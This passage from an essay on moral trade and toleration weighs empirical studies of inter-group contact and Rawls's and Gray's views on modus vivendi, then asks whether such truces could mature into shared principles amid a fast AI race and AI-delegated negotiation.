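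Some evidence also suggests that hostile groups become more tolerant when they deal with each other. The economist Saumitra Jha reported in 2013 that South Asian towns that had been medieval trading ports were about five times less prone to Hindu–Muslim riots between 1850 and 1950 than other towns. In those ports, Muslim merchants had access to overseas shipping that Hindus could not easily replace, so the two communities needed each other and developed local institutions for sharing the gains. The difference in rioting outlasted the original trade by centuries, although the ports may have differed from other towns in ways Jha couldn't measure, and the merchants were trading goods rather than moral concessions.

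An experiment in Iraq gives stronger evidence of cause and effect, but over a shorter period. In a 2020 study in *Science*, the political scientist Salma Mousa randomly assigned Christian footballers displaced by Islamic State to all-Christian teams or to teams with some Muslim players. Those with Muslim teammates were more likely to sign up for a mixed team the next season and to be training with Muslims six months later. They were not clearly more willing to visit a restaurant in a mostly Muslim city or attend a mixed social event. Contact changed how they treated the Muslims they played with much more than it changed how they treated strangers.

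Pelc's single imaginary trade had no clear effect on tolerance. This fits the pattern, since his respondents never met anybody. MacAskill thinks people tend to reflect on their values by dealing with others, and his interviewer, Wiblin, adds that this is especially true among equals, because they push back. A supreme ruler, or a power that can take whatever it wants without bargaining, hears fewer objections.

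### Rawls's objection and Gray's reply

Rawls would not have expected a peace between hostile powers to last just because it suited them both. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he compares a modus vivendi to a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. Each state keeps the treaty because it would lose by breaking it, but is ready to pursue its aims at the other's expense if circumstances change. His example is the Catholics and Protestants of the 16th century. Both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so either side would have stopped tolerating the other once it became strong enough.

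He contrasts this with an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles for their own moral reasons. A Protestant might believe that God wants only freely given faith, while an atheist might value the freedom to choose how to live. Both then have a reason to tolerate others even when their own side has a large majority, so the peace no longer depends on the balance of power.

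The political philosopher John Gray rejects the idea that a modus vivendi is second best. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), he argues that liberals have pursued toleration for two incompatible reasons. Some see it as a way to reach rational agreement on the best way of life, and others as a way for different ways of life to coexist in peace. He sides with the second group because he thinks there are many good ways to live, and no single right way to rank their conflicting values. He concludes that people need common institutions more than common values to live together in peace. He still sets limits, since regimes that practise genocide or torture, for example, make almost any worthwhile life impossible.

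Gray's view is close to that of Leibo and colleagues, and it requires less of rival powers than Rawls's does. Rawls was describing citizens of a democracy who already accept one another as free and equal, which is much more than two armed powers are likely to share. But Gray has no strong answer to a group that values victory more than peace. He holds that nearly every way of life has interests that make coexistence worth pursuing, which is a claim about what groups happen to want. A power that expects to win with few losses might be the exception, and Rawls was worried about such a power.

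Changing values complicate Rawls's side of the argument too. An overlapping consensus protects peace from changes in power, but it depends on moral beliefs that may not survive reflection. If the Protestants come to believe that God welcomes forced conversions, they lose their moral reason for toleration. A modus vivendi is less exposed to this problem, because a group can change its religion and still want to avoid a ruinous war. The safest peace would have both kinds of support, so that one would remain after a change in either power or belief.

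### From a truce to a shared principle

Rawls thought that a modus vivendi could develop into an overlapping consensus. People might reluctantly accept rules such as toleration to end a conflict. Most people's moral outlooks are loose enough to leave room for such rules, and after living under the rules, people may come to value what they achieve. When the rules later conflict with their religion or philosophy, many will adjust those beliefs. Groups first learn to trust each other over basic political rights, and then come to agree about more.

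Repeated moral trade could make groups more open to each other's values. Each kept promise gives the parties some reason to trust the next, and a pure trade also lets each side see the other do something it thinks good. After eating vegetarian meals for 20 years as his side of a trade, Paul may have a better opinion of vegetarians and perhaps of their arguments. Mixed trades seem less promising, because a group that protects a forest only for money mainly learns how much someone else values the forest.

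History is only partly encouraging. Catholics and Protestants in Germany kept disagreeing after the Thirty Years' War ended in 1648, but they never fought another religious war on that scale, and most of them gradually came to defend toleration as a principle. Moral trade was at most one of many causes, along with exhaustion and changes in religious thought. The earlier peace of 1555 had lasted more than 60 years without producing such a principle. In the United States, three decades of compromises over slavery made neither side more willing to accept the other's view, and the many northerners who opposed slavery would have been wrong to accept it.

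Trade alone therefore seems unlikely to turn a truce into a consensus. It can keep the parties in contact and give them something to lose, while arguments and new generations change what they believe. The balance of power has to last long enough for beliefs to change, which has usually taken generations where it has happened. A race to build advanced AI might allow only a few years. AI delegates could also reduce contact between the parties. Jha's merchants had to deal with each other in person, but if delegates negotiate and carry out every trade, the citizens of two rival powers could exchange concessions for a century without meeting.
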